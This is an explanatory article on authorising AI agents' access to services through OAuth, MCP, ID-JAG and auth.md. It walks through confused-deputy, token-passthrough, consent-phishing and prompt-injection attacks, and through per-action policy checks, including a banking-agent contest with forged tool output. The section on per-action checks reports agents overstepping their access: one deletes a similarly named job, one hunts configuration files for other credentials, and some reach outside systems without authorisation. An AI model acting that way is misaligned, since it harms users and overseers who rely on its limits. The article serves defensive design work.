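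The company also has to assume that the assistant will do what the manager meant. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves a machinery purchase with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger order and a different shipping address. An ordinary OAuth token would stay valid, but Tsipursky argues that the system should cancel the approval and ask again.

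An assistant that can operate a browser might press the "approve" button for the manager if she is already signed in. The database company could reduce this risk by asking for a fingerprint or a passkey at the moment of consent, or by sending the request to her phone. Either would be stronger evidence that she took part, although she could still approve without reading the request.

### Consent reused for another client

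The OAuth flow is harder to secure when another company's service sits between the assistant and the database. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that an MCP deployment may include several clients, servers and authorisation servers, along with the databases and other services behind them.

Suppose the assistant reaches the database through a connector, an MCP server that links many assistants to many business databases. The connector has one client_id with the database company and uses it for every assistant. When the manager first approves the connector, the database company's authorisation server sets a cookie in her browser so that it won't have to ask her again. The cookie shows that she approved the connector, but not which assistant she was using.

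Later, a stranger's program registers with the same connector, and the manager follows a link that starts a sign-in for that program. The authorisation server finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The connector then issues its own code to the program, which can use the customer records as though it were acting for the manager.

When a trusted intermediary uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party, security engineers call it the confused deputy problem. Obsidian Security says many companies have this kind of arrangement.

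According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the attack depends on four conditions:

- The connector uses one fixed client_id for all its clients.
- It lets clients register themselves.
- The authorisation server remembers consent with a cookie.
- The connector doesn't get the user's consent for each client.

The connector's operator can't change how another company stores consent, and closing registration would also shut out legitimate assistants. So the connector should ask for the manager's consent itself. It must keep a record of the clients she has approved and check it before sending her to the database company. If a client isn't in the record, the connector shows her a consent page with the client's name, the permissions it would get and the address that would receive its code.

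The connector must tie any cookie it sets to a particular client. A cookie that recorded the manager's consent but not the client it was for would recreate the fault.

The connector gives each sign-in a random value, called `state`, which must match when the browser returns. The connector must store this value only after the manager approves, because if it were stored earlier, a crafted request could complete the sign-in without her approval. It must also accept the value only once and make it expire soon, for instance after ten minutes.

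### Tokens meant for another service

A connector has to recognise the assistant and also needs its own permission to use the database. One shortcut is to use the same token for both. The assistant sends the connector a token for the database, and the connector passes it on unchanged. MCP forbids this practice, which is known as token passthrough.

The basic fault is that the connector doesn't check the token's audience. If it accepts tokens meant for other services, an attacker who breaks into one of those services and steals a token may be able to use it at the connector as well.

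Forwarding the token makes it harder to investigate what happened. The connector may be unable to read the token, so it can't tell which assistant it is serving. In the database company's logs, the request may appear to come from a different party than the connector that sent it. A client with a database token can also easily avoid any limit the connector places on it by going to the database directly.

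To fix this, the connector should accept only tokens issued for it and get a separate token for its own calls to the database. Separate tokens also let the connector cut off a misbehaving assistant without interrupting everyone else.

Model Context Protocol favours separate tokens even for a connector that only relays requests, where a developer might reasonably see little gain from a second token. Its reason is that the connector may need security controls later, and they are easier to add if the tokens have been separate from the start. I think the audience check is a stronger reason, because even a simple relay needs it.

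### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker asks for access through a genuine OAuth consent page and persuades the user to agree. The attack doesn't depend on any fault in the OAuth software. Strong passwords and two-factor authentication don't prevent it, because the legitimate user has signed in.

Google's threat-intelligence team described a campaign of this kind in June 2025. Callers posing as IT support targeted companies that kept customer records in Salesforce. They persuaded employees to approve a modified version of Data Loader, a tool for importing and exporting Salesforce data in bulk. The callers controlled the app and used it to copy customer data. Some of the companies later received demands for money. In August, Google disclosed that similar activity had affected one of its own Salesforce databases, which held contact details for small and medium-sized businesses.

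The manager could receive the same kind of call about her assistant. A consent page that follows the MCP guidance would show her the client's name, the specific permissions requested and the redirect address. It would also prevent other websites from embedding it, since embedding can be used to trick people into clicking a button they can't see.

These measures help a user who reads the page and knows what to expect, but probably help much less when a confident caller has an explanation for every odd detail. A company with valuable records would be safer letting employees approve only apps that an administrator has already accepted. Keeping bulk export out of `records:write` would also limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

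### Whether people understand consent pages

The best-known evidence on permission pages comes from phones. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

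Those results are old, and they concern a page that people saw whenever they installed an app. A manager who connects a new assistant to her employer's database may read more carefully. But "write access to customer records" is no clearer than many phone permissions, and she also has to predict what an AI agent will do with that access. A study of consent pages for agents would be more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one.

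Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding* reports on a recent survey by Signicat, which sells identity checks, on how much European consumers are willing to delegate to AI. Only 15% would trust AI to use their digital identity, and 14% would let it sign an application or a contract. 39% would be more comfortable if they had the final approval.

These figures show some demand for an approval step, but they don't show that people would notice a mistake at that step. An approval page that reassures customers without informing them could make matters worse.

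Tsipursky suggests a better test, in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request in a simulation and then changes one of the terms, and the researchers measure whether employees notice. The database company could similarly show managers a request to edit one record and a request to edit all of them, then ask what each request would allow.

### Asking for less

A company that can't rely on users to read carefully can narrow the permissions, most simply by letting users refuse some of them. In 2026, Cloudflare began letting client owners mark certain scopes as optional, so users can deselect them on the consent page. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) explains that Cloudflare had MCP servers in mind, since agents tend to request every permission they might need.

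The manager could then allow edits and refuse exports. But the client's owner decides which scopes are optional, so a developer who wants excessive access can mark them all as required. The manager also has to know which scopes the task needs.

#### Adding scopes on demand

An assistant can instead begin with a small permission and ask for more as needed. In the example, it would first get a token with `records:read` and use it to find the customer. When it tried to change the phone number, the server would refuse with error 403 and name the missing scope, `records:write`. The assistant would then send the manager back to the consent page.

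If the assistant requests write access only when it is about to write, the request should be easier for the user to judge. If the assistant never needs write access, she never grants it. The server should name all the missing scopes at once, so that she doesn't have to approve them one by one, and the assistant should give up after a few failed attempts.

One drawback is that permissions build up. Under the July 2026 rules, an assistant that needs a new scope also asks again for all the scopes it requested before, so that the new token keeps them. After a few months, the assistant might be able to edit records, send invoices and export reports, even though each request made sense at the time. The database company could counter this by making write access expire sooner than read access.

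More requests also mean more consent pages. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warned of "consent exhaustion" at a 2026 conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

#### Rich Authorization Requests

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension, let a client describe the access it wants in detail. The client sends a structured list in place of a short scope name, or alongside one. For the manager's errand, the list might contain this entry:

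```json
{
  "type": "customer_record_update",
  "actions": ["update"],
  "identifier": "customer-4821",
  "field": "phone",
  "old_value": "555-0142",
  "new_value": "555-0187"
}
```

The consent page could then show the manager the assistant's exact request, to change this customer's phone number from 555-0142 to 555-0187. She can check that against the customer's email, which she couldn't do with a request for "write access to customer records". If she approves, the authorisation server attaches the same details to the token.

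The database company's server also has to enforce those details. If it checks only that the token is valid and permits updates, the agent could use the manager's approval of one change to make thousands.

RAR takes more work than scopes. The database company has to define the `customer_record_update` type and write software that turns each request into a sentence people understand. The assistant has to identify the record before it asks for permission to change it, so it needs read access first. And if the manager wants 30 numbers corrected, she must either approve 30 requests or read a list of 30 changes, which people may not do carefully.

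Some uses of RAR are much broader. Help Net Security reports that Descope's product uses it to let a shopping agent browse a catalogue and place orders but not access account settings or payment methods. Three or four ordinary scopes could set the same limits. RAR is more valuable when the limit concerns a particular record, an amount of money or a named recipient.

RAR also isn't among the standards behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation rules, so an MCP client can't assume it will be available. A company that adopted RAR would have to arrange support with each agent provider.

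### Agents with nobody at the screen

The OAuth flow relies on a person being available when the client asks for access. An assistant that works overnight has nobody to show a consent page to, and it may need a permission that the manager didn't foresee. The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, has been debating how to handle such agents.

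By July 2025, members had discussed a proposal for calls that an operator doesn't trust its agent to make unsupervised (Sakimura, 2025). The agent would ask a person to approve the call before making it. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that an existing method, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), might already cover this.

With CIBA, the client asks the authorisation server to contact the user on another device. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent finds a flight overnight, holds the fare and sends the customer a request showing the airline, times and total price. She approves it on her phone in the morning. The same method would suit the manager's errand, because a phone number can usually wait until morning, but not an agent that had to respond to a fault within seconds.

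IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), from a meeting on 1 June, record George Fletcher's count of 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Fletcher had used Claude to find and assess them, and he asked how many described working systems and how many were AI-generated. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports more than 70 drafts by August. The two counts may not be comparable, since Fletcher had also collected more than 70 links, some to work from outside the IETF.

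The members disagreed about whether OAuth can be adapted for agents. Dick Hardt said it lacks the right foundation and promoted a new protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments at the time. Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick repairs to existing OAuth systems from replacing the infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

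Hjelm's complaint seems fair, because "acting with little human involvement" covers quite different cases. An assistant that finishes the manager's errand after she has gone home still acts for her, and the question is how far her earlier consent extends. An agent that monitors the database for its own operator has no user to ask for consent.

Kasselman (2026), in a draft from June, treats authority that a user delegates separately from authority that an agent obtains for itself. Two other drafts keep the user's consent as the starting point:

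- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, would have a signed-in user approve a particular copy of an agent. The resulting token would work only for that copy and at one service, and the agent could pass on a reduced share of its authority.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and tasks that pass through a chain of agents.

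All three are individual drafts. Anyone can submit one, and none is a standard or has the IETF's endorsement.

The group held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, says the meetings examine whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. She also cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

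At the IETF's next full meeting, in San Francisco, the group met with another that works on identities for running software. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports a discussion of whether a client_id identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. OAuth has often been vague about this. The difference affects consent if the manager's assistant creates a subagent to make the edit. The subagent may be covered if she approved the software, but it needs its own authority if she approved only one running copy.

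More detailed records would help the database company answer such questions, but they could also reveal more about users. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and lets her attend a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline needs some of those details, but it doesn't need to know about the interview. If every service received the full instruction and a lasting identifier for the user, the services could combine what they knew about her.

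Flanagan points out that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. That would suit many consumer services better than the database company, which has to know that whoever approved the change works for its customer.

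## Registration on the word of an agent provider or a user

An agent that can't open a browser can't show its user a consent page, but it may still be able to identify its software, for example with a CIMD file. WorkOS's *How an MCP client should tell your OAuth server who it is* (2026) lists the questions that would remain open: which person the agent is acting for, whether that person has an account, what the agent may do before anybody vouches for it, and how to cut it off later. WorkOS has a reason to stress this gap because it sells sign-in software that addresses it, but the gap is real because a CIMD file doesn't identify the user.

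The database company can instead rely on the agent provider, which can vouch for the manager because it knows she has signed in to the assistant. If the company doesn't trust the provider, the manager can sign in with the database company herself and confirm that the assistant is acting for her.

### A signed statement from the provider

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, defines the ID-JAG, a signed statement from a trusted issuer that a client is acting for a named user. (JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a standard format for signed data.) The issuer is commonly an employer's identity provider, through which staff sign in to all their work applications. Its statement lets one application get access to another without a separate approval from the user. The draft also allows other trusted issuers,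 which can include agent providers.

For the manager's errand, the contents of the statement might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://assistant.example",
  "sub": "user-7f31",
  "aud": "https://auth.database.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "jti": "a91c-0047",
  "iat": 1780000000,
  "exp": 1780000300,
  "auth_time": 1779998000,
  "email": "manager@employer.example",
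  "email_verified": true
}
```

The times are in seconds. The statement is valid for 300 seconds, or five minutes. The manager last signed in to the assistant about 33 minutes before the provider issued the statement.

The assistant sends the statement to the database company. WorkOS's *For apps*, a guide for services, lists the checks the company should make:

| Check | What could happen without it |
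|---|---|
| The issuer (`iss`) is on the company's list of trusted providers | Anyone could set up a server and vouch for anybody |
| The signature matches a key the provider has published | A stranger could write a statement in the provider's name |
| The audience (`aud`) is this authorisation server | Another service that received a statement about the manager could use it here |
| The statement has not expired (`exp`), and its issue time (`iat`) is not far in the future | A copy from last year would still work |
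| The company has not seen this identifier (`jti`) before | Someone who copied the statement could use it a second time |
| The `client_id` belongs to a known provider | The statement could name unrelated software |
| The user signed in recently (`auth_time`), by default within the last hour | A session left open for months could keep producing new statements |
| The provider has verified an email address or phone number | The company would have nothing to match with an account |

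To catch reuse, the company must remember each statement's identifier for at least as long as the statement could work. If a statement is valid for five minutes and the company allows an extra minute for clocks that disagree, it must remember the identifier for at least six minutes. If the company runs several servers, they need to share the list of identifiers, or a thief could use one copied statement once at each server.

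If the manager's last sign-in is too old, the database company returns a `login_required` error. She then has to sign in again at the agent provider, because signing in at the database company would not change the sign-in time in the provider's statement. WorkOS recommends this check for every statement, even one about a user the company already knows.

The draft by Parecki and colleagues lets the company's authorisation server decide whether to accept a valid statement, which scopes to allow and what token to issue. The draft also allows a statement to carry the detailed permissions of Rich Authorization Requests, which could limit the token to one phone number, but the example above includes no details of the errand.

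The database company also has to assume that the provider got the manager's consent before vouching for her. WorkOS's *For agent providers* requires this consent, but the company can't see whether she gave it. Karl McGuinness, who co-wrote the draft, points out in a blog post that agreeing to use an agent doesn't mean agreeing to let its provider identify the user to a particular service. He wants this consent to be explicit, limited to one service and separately revocable, and he wants the service to keep a record of it.

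All of this depends on the list of trusted providers. WorkOS advises services to guard changes to the list as carefully as any other sign-in setting, and to choose the name users see for each provider, since a dishonest provider could pick a misleading one. A service can also require more from a provider, such as evidence that the user signed in with a second proof of identity. According to McGuinness, a client has no standard way to find out which providers a service trusts. The assistant may therefore learn that its provider isn't on the list only when the company rejects the statement.

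### Three ways to register with auth.md

WorkOS published auth.md in May 2026 as an open protocol for registering agents. *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (WorkOS, 2026) describes it as both a document, which is a text file of registration instructions on the service's website, and a protocol, which is a small set of web addresses where agents register. The authoritative source for those addresses is still the machine-readable settings, which a standard MCP client can already find.

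The protocol is still changing. Lumar's *auth.md* (2026), an entry in a guide to how well websites support agents, gives the version as 0.6.0, released on 10 June and still current in late August. It classifies adoption as "early pilots". Besides WorkOS, three services were listed as live, and nobody had independently counted the rest.

An agent can register in three ways, and a service chooses which to accept:

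| Route | What the assistant presents | Access before a claim step | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-vouched | An ID-JAG | Full agreed scopes if the company has already linked the provider's user to an account or creates a new account, otherwise none | Full agreed scopes |
| Anonymous | Nothing | Limited scopes, such as `api.read` | Full agreed scopes, such as `api.read` and `api.write` |
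| User-confirmed | The manager's email address | None | Full agreed scopes |

In the claim step, a signed-in person confirms that a registered agent acts for them. On every route, the service first gives the agent a statement, signed by the service, that identifies the registration. The agent exchanges this statement for an access token, and the service sets the token's scopes based on whether anyone has claimed the agent. When the token expires, the agent can exchange the same statement for a new token, until the statement itself expires.

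The anonymous route lets an agent start work before a person is available. In WorkOS's *Teaching your API to onboard AI agents* (2026), an agent registers this way, explores a demonstration service with read-only access, and then asks its user to claim it. This could be useful if the manager wanted the assistant to try out a database before she chose one. It wouldn't help with the phone number, because an unclaimed assistant should have no access to her employer's records.

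"Read-only" access can sound safer than it is. For a company that stores customer lists, a stranger reading them is one of the worst things that could happen, so unclaimed agents should get sample data or an empty workspace. WorkOS's *Agent Registration*, the documentation for its own product, says that anonymous registration works well when an organisation owns the data, provided that unclaimed agents have restricted permissions. Organisations own these customer lists, but an anonymous agent has given no evidence that it works for any of them.

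Anonymous registration also needs limits, since anybody can request it. WorkOS suggests allowing five registrations an hour from one network address and 100 an hour for the whole service. At 100 an hour, it would take 625 days to create 1.5 million agents, as many as Wiz found on Moltbook. But an attacker with 20 network addresses could use up the hourly allowance and shut out honest newcomers. The service could respond by sending newcomers to the user-confirmed route until the attack ends.

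### Why a matching email is not enough

Suppose the agent provider vouches for `manager@employer.example`, and the database company finds an account with that address. If the company automatically connects the assistant to that account, any provider on its trust list can get into any account on the system by vouching for the account's address.

A dishonest provider would only need to sign a statement that marks the manager's email address as verified. The signature, audience and expiry time would all be valid. Anyone who stole an honest provider's signing key could do the same. This would work even if the manager had never used the provider. With ten trusted providers, each of the 50,000 accounts would be only as safe as the least secure provider.

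The sample code in WorkOS's launch post finds or creates a user from a verified email and then issues a credential, with no confirmation in between. It may have left that step out to keep the example short. The current guide is explicit that services must not link accounts silently, and it gives this order:

1. If the company has already linked this issuer and user identifier to an account, it uses that account.
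2. If there is no link but the verified email or phone number matches an account, the account holder must sign in and confirm.
3. If nothing matches, the company creates an account or refuses.

The manager's first errand falls under the second rule. The company withholds access and returns a code and a link, and she signs in as usual. If her employer requires its own sign-in system or a second proof of identity, she must use that too, so the provider's statement doesn't exempt her from the employer's rules. The confirmation page might ask whether she wants to link her account to the provider. Once she agrees, later statements about her from the same provider fall under the first rule, and the assistant can work without interrupting her.

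Confirmation greatly reduces the damage a bad provider can do. If 300 of the 50,000 account holders had linked that provider, it could misuse only those 300 accounts. The company would then need to remove the provider from its list and revoke the credentials it had issued on the provider's word.

The third rule carries a smaller risk. A dishonest provider could open an account for someone who doesn't have one yet, then wait for that person to sign up with the same address. The company can guard against this by showing new users any agents already linked to their address and asking them to approve each one again. For the manager's errand, the company should probably refuse to create an account, since a new one would be empty.

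### The claim step

If the agent provider can't issue ID-JAGs, or the company doesn't trust it, the assistant can use the user-confirmed route. In the current guide, it works like this:

1. The assistant registers with the manager's email address. The company returns a link, a six-digit code and a claim token, a secret that the assistant keeps.
2. The assistant shows the manager the link and the code.
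3. She opens the link, signs in and types the code into the company's page.
4. Meanwhile, the assistant checks every few seconds whether she has finished. Once she has, the company gives it an access token.

The service never emails the code. Unlike Moltbook's claim by public post, this connects the agent to an account at the service itself.

The six-digit code lasts ten minutes and has 1,000,000 possible values. A limit on guesses is essential because without one, a program making 100 guesses a second could try 60,000 codes in that time, which would give it a 6% chance of guessing correctly. WorkOS asks for "tight" limits but doesn't give a number. If the company allowed five guesses, for example, the chance would be 0.0005%.

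The company should also apply the limit to failed guesses across the whole registration, and perhaps across all registrations that name the same email address. An agent can request a new code when the old one expires, and if each new code allowed five more guesses, a thousand codes would raise the chance of at least one success to about 0.5%.

#### Tying the code to the manager

Suppose a stranger intercepts the link and the code. If any signed-in user could enter the code, the stranger could claim the manager's assistant for his own account. This wouldn't give him access to her employer's records, but the assistant would then work in his account and might put her customer's details there. He would also get anything the assistant had created before the claim.

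To prevent this, the company stores the manager's email address with the registration. When someone opens the page, and again when they submit the code, the company checks that they are signed in with that address. WorkOS says its own product returns an `email_mismatch` error if the addresses differ. Anyone trying to guess the code would then also need to be signed in as the manager.

The agent supplies the email address, though, so the check doesn't show that the manager asked for this agent. A stranger's agent could register with her address, receive a valid code and send it to her with a plausible message about reconnecting the database. If she signed in and typed the code, the stranger's agent would get access to her account. The consent phishing of Salesforce customers exploited the same weakness, and a longer code wouldn't fix it. The confirmation page should at least show what the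 agent could do and warn her to continue only if she started the request herself.

#### The code in WorkOS's own product

The first version of auth.md moved the code in the opposite direction. The service emailed the user a link to a page with the code, and she read the code to the agent, which submitted it. WorkOS's product still works this way, except that the user must now sign in before seeing the code.

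Each design has a different weak point. The limit on attempts matters more when the agent submits the code, because a dishonest agent can guess codes itself. A longer code also makes guessing harder. WorkOS's documentation uses BCDF-GHJK as a sample, and if real codes are eight letters drawn from 20 consonants, there are 25.6 billion possible codes. When the user types the code on the service's page, she at least never has to give a code to a program that might be lying about who runs it.

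As of September 2026, WorkOS's documentation for the product covers the anonymous and user-confirmed routes but doesn't list ID-JAGs. The provider-vouched route may therefore be harder to adopt than the open guide suggests.

#### Credentials from before the claim

An agent that started anonymously already holds a token when its user claims it. In the first version, the service gave the agent's existing API key more permissions, so anyone who had copied the key earlier would have gained them too.

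The current guide tells services to revoke the old access tokens and issue a new one. It still warns that a copied token gains the new scopes, but this warning seems to be left over from the earlier design. An unclaimed agent also holds the service's signed statement about its registration, and the service grants scopes according to the registration's current state. After the claim, the service should reject the old statement along with the old tokens. Otherwise, a thief with a copy of the statement could exchange it for a token with write access.

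In WorkOS's product, the new token identifies both the agent's registration and the user who authorised it. Unlike a shared login, the token keeps the two distinct in the database company's logs.

### McGuinness's criticism

McGuinness thinks auth.md got the most important decision right by using ID-JAG. He also credits WorkOS with seeing that "just use OAuth" is too vague for developers, who need to know which files to fetch, which addresses to call and what the user will see. He considers the anonymous and user-confirmed routes useful but a separate problem, and concentrates on the provider-vouched route.

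He objects that auth.md introduced new ways to do things OAuth could already do. He was writing about the first version, which WorkOS's *auth.md* describes. In that version, an agent sent its ID-JAG to a special address, `/agent/auth`, and got a credential back. OAuth services already issue tokens from a standard address, the token endpoint, which existing software libraries, gateways and logging tools support. A service that adopted auth.md would have to build and maintain a second system for the same job.

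McGuinness accepts that products sometimes have to ship before the standards are ready, and several of the standards he recommends are themselves drafts. He would allow a separate address for setting up accounts and registering clients, as long as it doesn't issue tokens. Whether or not his post prompted them, later versions made several of the changes he wanted:

| First version | What McGuinness wanted | Current version |
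|---|---|---|
| `/agent/auth` issues credentials | The agent presents its ID-JAG at the token endpoint | The token endpoint issues all tokens, but the ID-JAG first goes to `/agent/identity` |
| One special address for revocation | OAuth's standard address for revoking a token, and a shared channel for news about users | Two separate addresses, each based on an existing standard |
| `verified_email` is a separate kind of assertion | An ordinary ID-JAG with a verified email | WorkOS dropped it in version 0.6.0 and moved the email route to a type of its own |
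| Its own error codes | OAuth's existing codes where they fit | OAuth's codes at the token endpoint, its own at `/agent/identity` |

His point about `verified_email` doesn't quite fit how the first version described it. In that version, the agent supplied only an email address, and the service contacted the user to confirm it. No provider had signed anything, so it makes more sense to treat `verified_email` as a form of user confirmation, as WorkOS did, than to fold it into ID-JAG.

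The main remaining difference is the extra exchange at `/agent/identity`. WorkOS defends it by saying that it lets a service grant different scopes before and after a claim. That is a good reason on the anonymous route, but a weaker one when a trusted provider vouches for a user whose account is already linked, because nothing is left to claim and the token endpoint could accept the ID-JAG directly. The disagreement is mostly about added work and compatibility, and McGuinness doesn't argue that the extra step makes the manager's account less safe.

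### When an administrator decides

Both auth.md and the ordinary OAuth flow leave the decision to the manager, but many employers would rather make it themselves. MCP's optional Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension lets them do so, and it became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). It also uses an ID-JAG, but the employer's identity provider issues it, rather than the agent provider.

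Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the sequence. With the manager's assistant, it would go like this:

1. An administrator at her employer approves the database company's MCP server for certain staff, such as the sales team.
2. The manager signs in to the assistant with her work account, and the assistant keeps the identity provider's proof of that sign-in.
3. When the assistant needs the database, it sends the proof to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG.
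4. The identity provider checks the employer's policy, including her groups and role. If the policy doesn't allow the connection, the assistant gets an error.
5. If it does, the assistant exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token from the database company's authorisation server.

The manager never sees a consent page for the database. The specification tells clients not to send her to one, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* says a connector becomes available once the administrator has enabled it. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* adds that users inherit access through their existing groups and roles. The service still issues its own tokens. Atlassian, which was testing the extension in a private beta, describes checking the employer's statement and then creating its own access tokens with limited scopes.

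An administrator who reviews a connector once may do it more carefully than 200 employees who each see a consent page while trying to finish something else. The employer can also withdraw access in one place when somebody leaves. But an administrator's mistake affects everyone in the group, and the approval is further removed from the task. The administrator decides that the sales team may use the database through the assistant, possibly months before the manager asks the assistant to correct a phone number. Model Context Protocol recommends the extension for workplaces and describes individual consent as ideal for consumers.

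The two systems also link accounts differently. According to Model Context Protocol's page, services should recognise a user by the identifier her identity provider gives her, falling back on her email address if her account predates the arrangement. The page doesn't mention asking her to confirm the link, whereas WorkOS's guide would require her to sign in first.

The difference is reasonable up to a point, because an employer already controls its employees' work accounts, whereas an agent provider vouches for people at thousands of unrelated organisations. But the database company serves many employers, each with its own identity provider. An administrator at one customer could create a user with the manager's email address, and the identity provider would sign a genuine statement about that user. If the database company searched all its customers' users for that address, the administrator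 would get into the manager's account. The company can prevent this by recording which identity provider belongs to which customer and accepting a match only among that customer's users.

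## Checks before each action

A per-action check allows or refuses one proposed tool call before it runs. An employer's administrator, a claim step or an OAuth consent page can each give the manager's assistant a valid token for the customer database, but they do so before the assistant has proposed a change, so they can't check that change.

An agent with authorised access to a system can still do something there that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. Another agent met a sign-in error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Neither case involved an attacker or a stolen token. In 2026, AI developers' own agents also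 reached outside systems without authorisation. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks on external infrastructure among its reasons for checking tool calls.

### From a proposed call to a logged decision

To change a customer record, the model inside an agent writes a request containing a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software then runs the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) places the check between the request and the tool. The check covers reading as well as writing, which makes sense for a customer list, since an agent that has read the list already has a copy.

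A check usually works like this:

1. The software intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It confirms that the agent's credential is still valid and covers this tool.
3. It compares the arguments with a policy stored outside the model.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides.
5. It logs the call, the decision and the reason.

A prompt injection can change which calls the model proposes, but it can't change the policy. For the manager's assistant, the database company might use this one:

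```json
{
  "allowed_tools": ["find_record", "update_record"],
  "editable_fields": ["phone", "email"],
  "max_records_per_call": 1,
  "max_updates_per_day": 20,
  "require_matching_old_value": true,
  "needs_approval": ["email"]
}
```

Changes to email addresses need approval because the manager's employer sends invoices to them. Suppose the customer's message contains a prompt injection, and the assistant proposes three calls:

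| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change customer 4821's phone number from 555-0142 to 555-0187 | Allow | It changes one permitted field, and the old number matches |
| Change customer 4821's email address to one at an unfamiliar domain | Hold for the manager | Email changes need approval |
| Export all customer records | Refuse | The export tool is not on the list |

The software refuses everything the policy doesn't allow, including exports, which the policy doesn't mention. The company therefore doesn't have to predict every harmful call.

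The daily limit works only if the software keeps a record of earlier calls. If it checked each call separately, the assistant could change thousands of phone numbers one at a time.

### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checking each action an agent takes. An agent's passport is a signed list of what the agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment. Before each tool call, a hook (code that runs automatically at a particular point in a program) in the agent's software sends the call to be compared with the passport and a set of rules. The rules use only simple comparisons and lists, so the same inputs always produce the same decision.

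The software refuses the call if the passport is suspended, if no rules cover the tool or if the checking service is unavailable. Refusing calls during an outage is safer for the records, but a fault in the checking service then stops every agent that depends on it. Operators can choose to let calls through instead, and the log records that choice.

The median delay was 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements. This excludes the request's round trip to the server, so users would wait somewhat longer. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, mostly to start a separate Python process. Even at that speed, ten tool calls would add less than two seconds to the manager's errand.

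Uchibeke also reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. By March 2026, the contest had produced 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, social engineering succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). Under the most restrictive policy, all 879 attempts failed, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

This comparison is much weaker evidence for the check than it looks. The permissive policy let the agent pay anyone, so the "successful" attacks were payments that the check was meant to allow. The restrictive policy let the agent pay nobody, so any program that refused every payment would also have scored zero.

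Contest participants also chose which policy level to attempt instead of being assigned one at random, and the hardest level attracted more persistent attackers. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software and runs the contest.

Zero successes in 879 attempts doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound, p, would come from this equation:

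(1 − p)⁸⁷⁹ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.34%. But attempts in the same session aren't independent, because they usually come from the same person trying related ideas. Uchibeke later counted 210 sessions at this level and calculated an upper bound of about 1.4% per session.

The contest also does not show how much legitimate work the check would refuse. The check refused 54.5% of the calls it judged, but those calls came from people trying to misuse the agent.

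### The same attacks with and without the check

Uchibeke's September follow-up, *APort Vault* (2026), is a better test. It replays 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the check. It also describes the March result of zero as "structural rather than empirical", because the policy in that test allowed no payments.

The most useful results come from three intermediate policies, which let the agent pay some recipients but not others:

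| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check refused only 187 of 25,640 proposed transfers, so it didn't prevent forbidden payments by blocking everything. The two columns cover slightly different sets of runs, but Uchibeke found a similar result across 68,970 matching pairs, where there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. The attacks came from 790 sessions, which gives an upper bound of 0.38% on the attack success rate per session.

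Without the check, the models paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of runs, a far better result than one might expect from the March figures. Five of the 14 models never paid one, and 67 of the 140 failures came from a single contest session.

Of the 140 forbidden payments, 112 had the same cause. Some participants typed text that imitated the output of the bank's tool for verifying recipients, and seven models sometimes acted as though the verification had happened. The check ignored the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the approved list, so the imitation did not affect it. Similarly, a line in the customer's email claiming that the manager had approved an export would not add the export tool to the database company's policy.

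This is still a company's test of its own product, in a simulated bank with one payment tool. The test included no ordinary tasks, so the share of legitimate work the check would refuse is unknown. A payment to an approved recipient also may not be one the account holder wanted.

### Rules for one task

The database company's policy has a similar limitation. It lets the assistant change any customer's phone number, even if the manager didn't ask for the change. A stricter fixed policy might block the next legitimate task.

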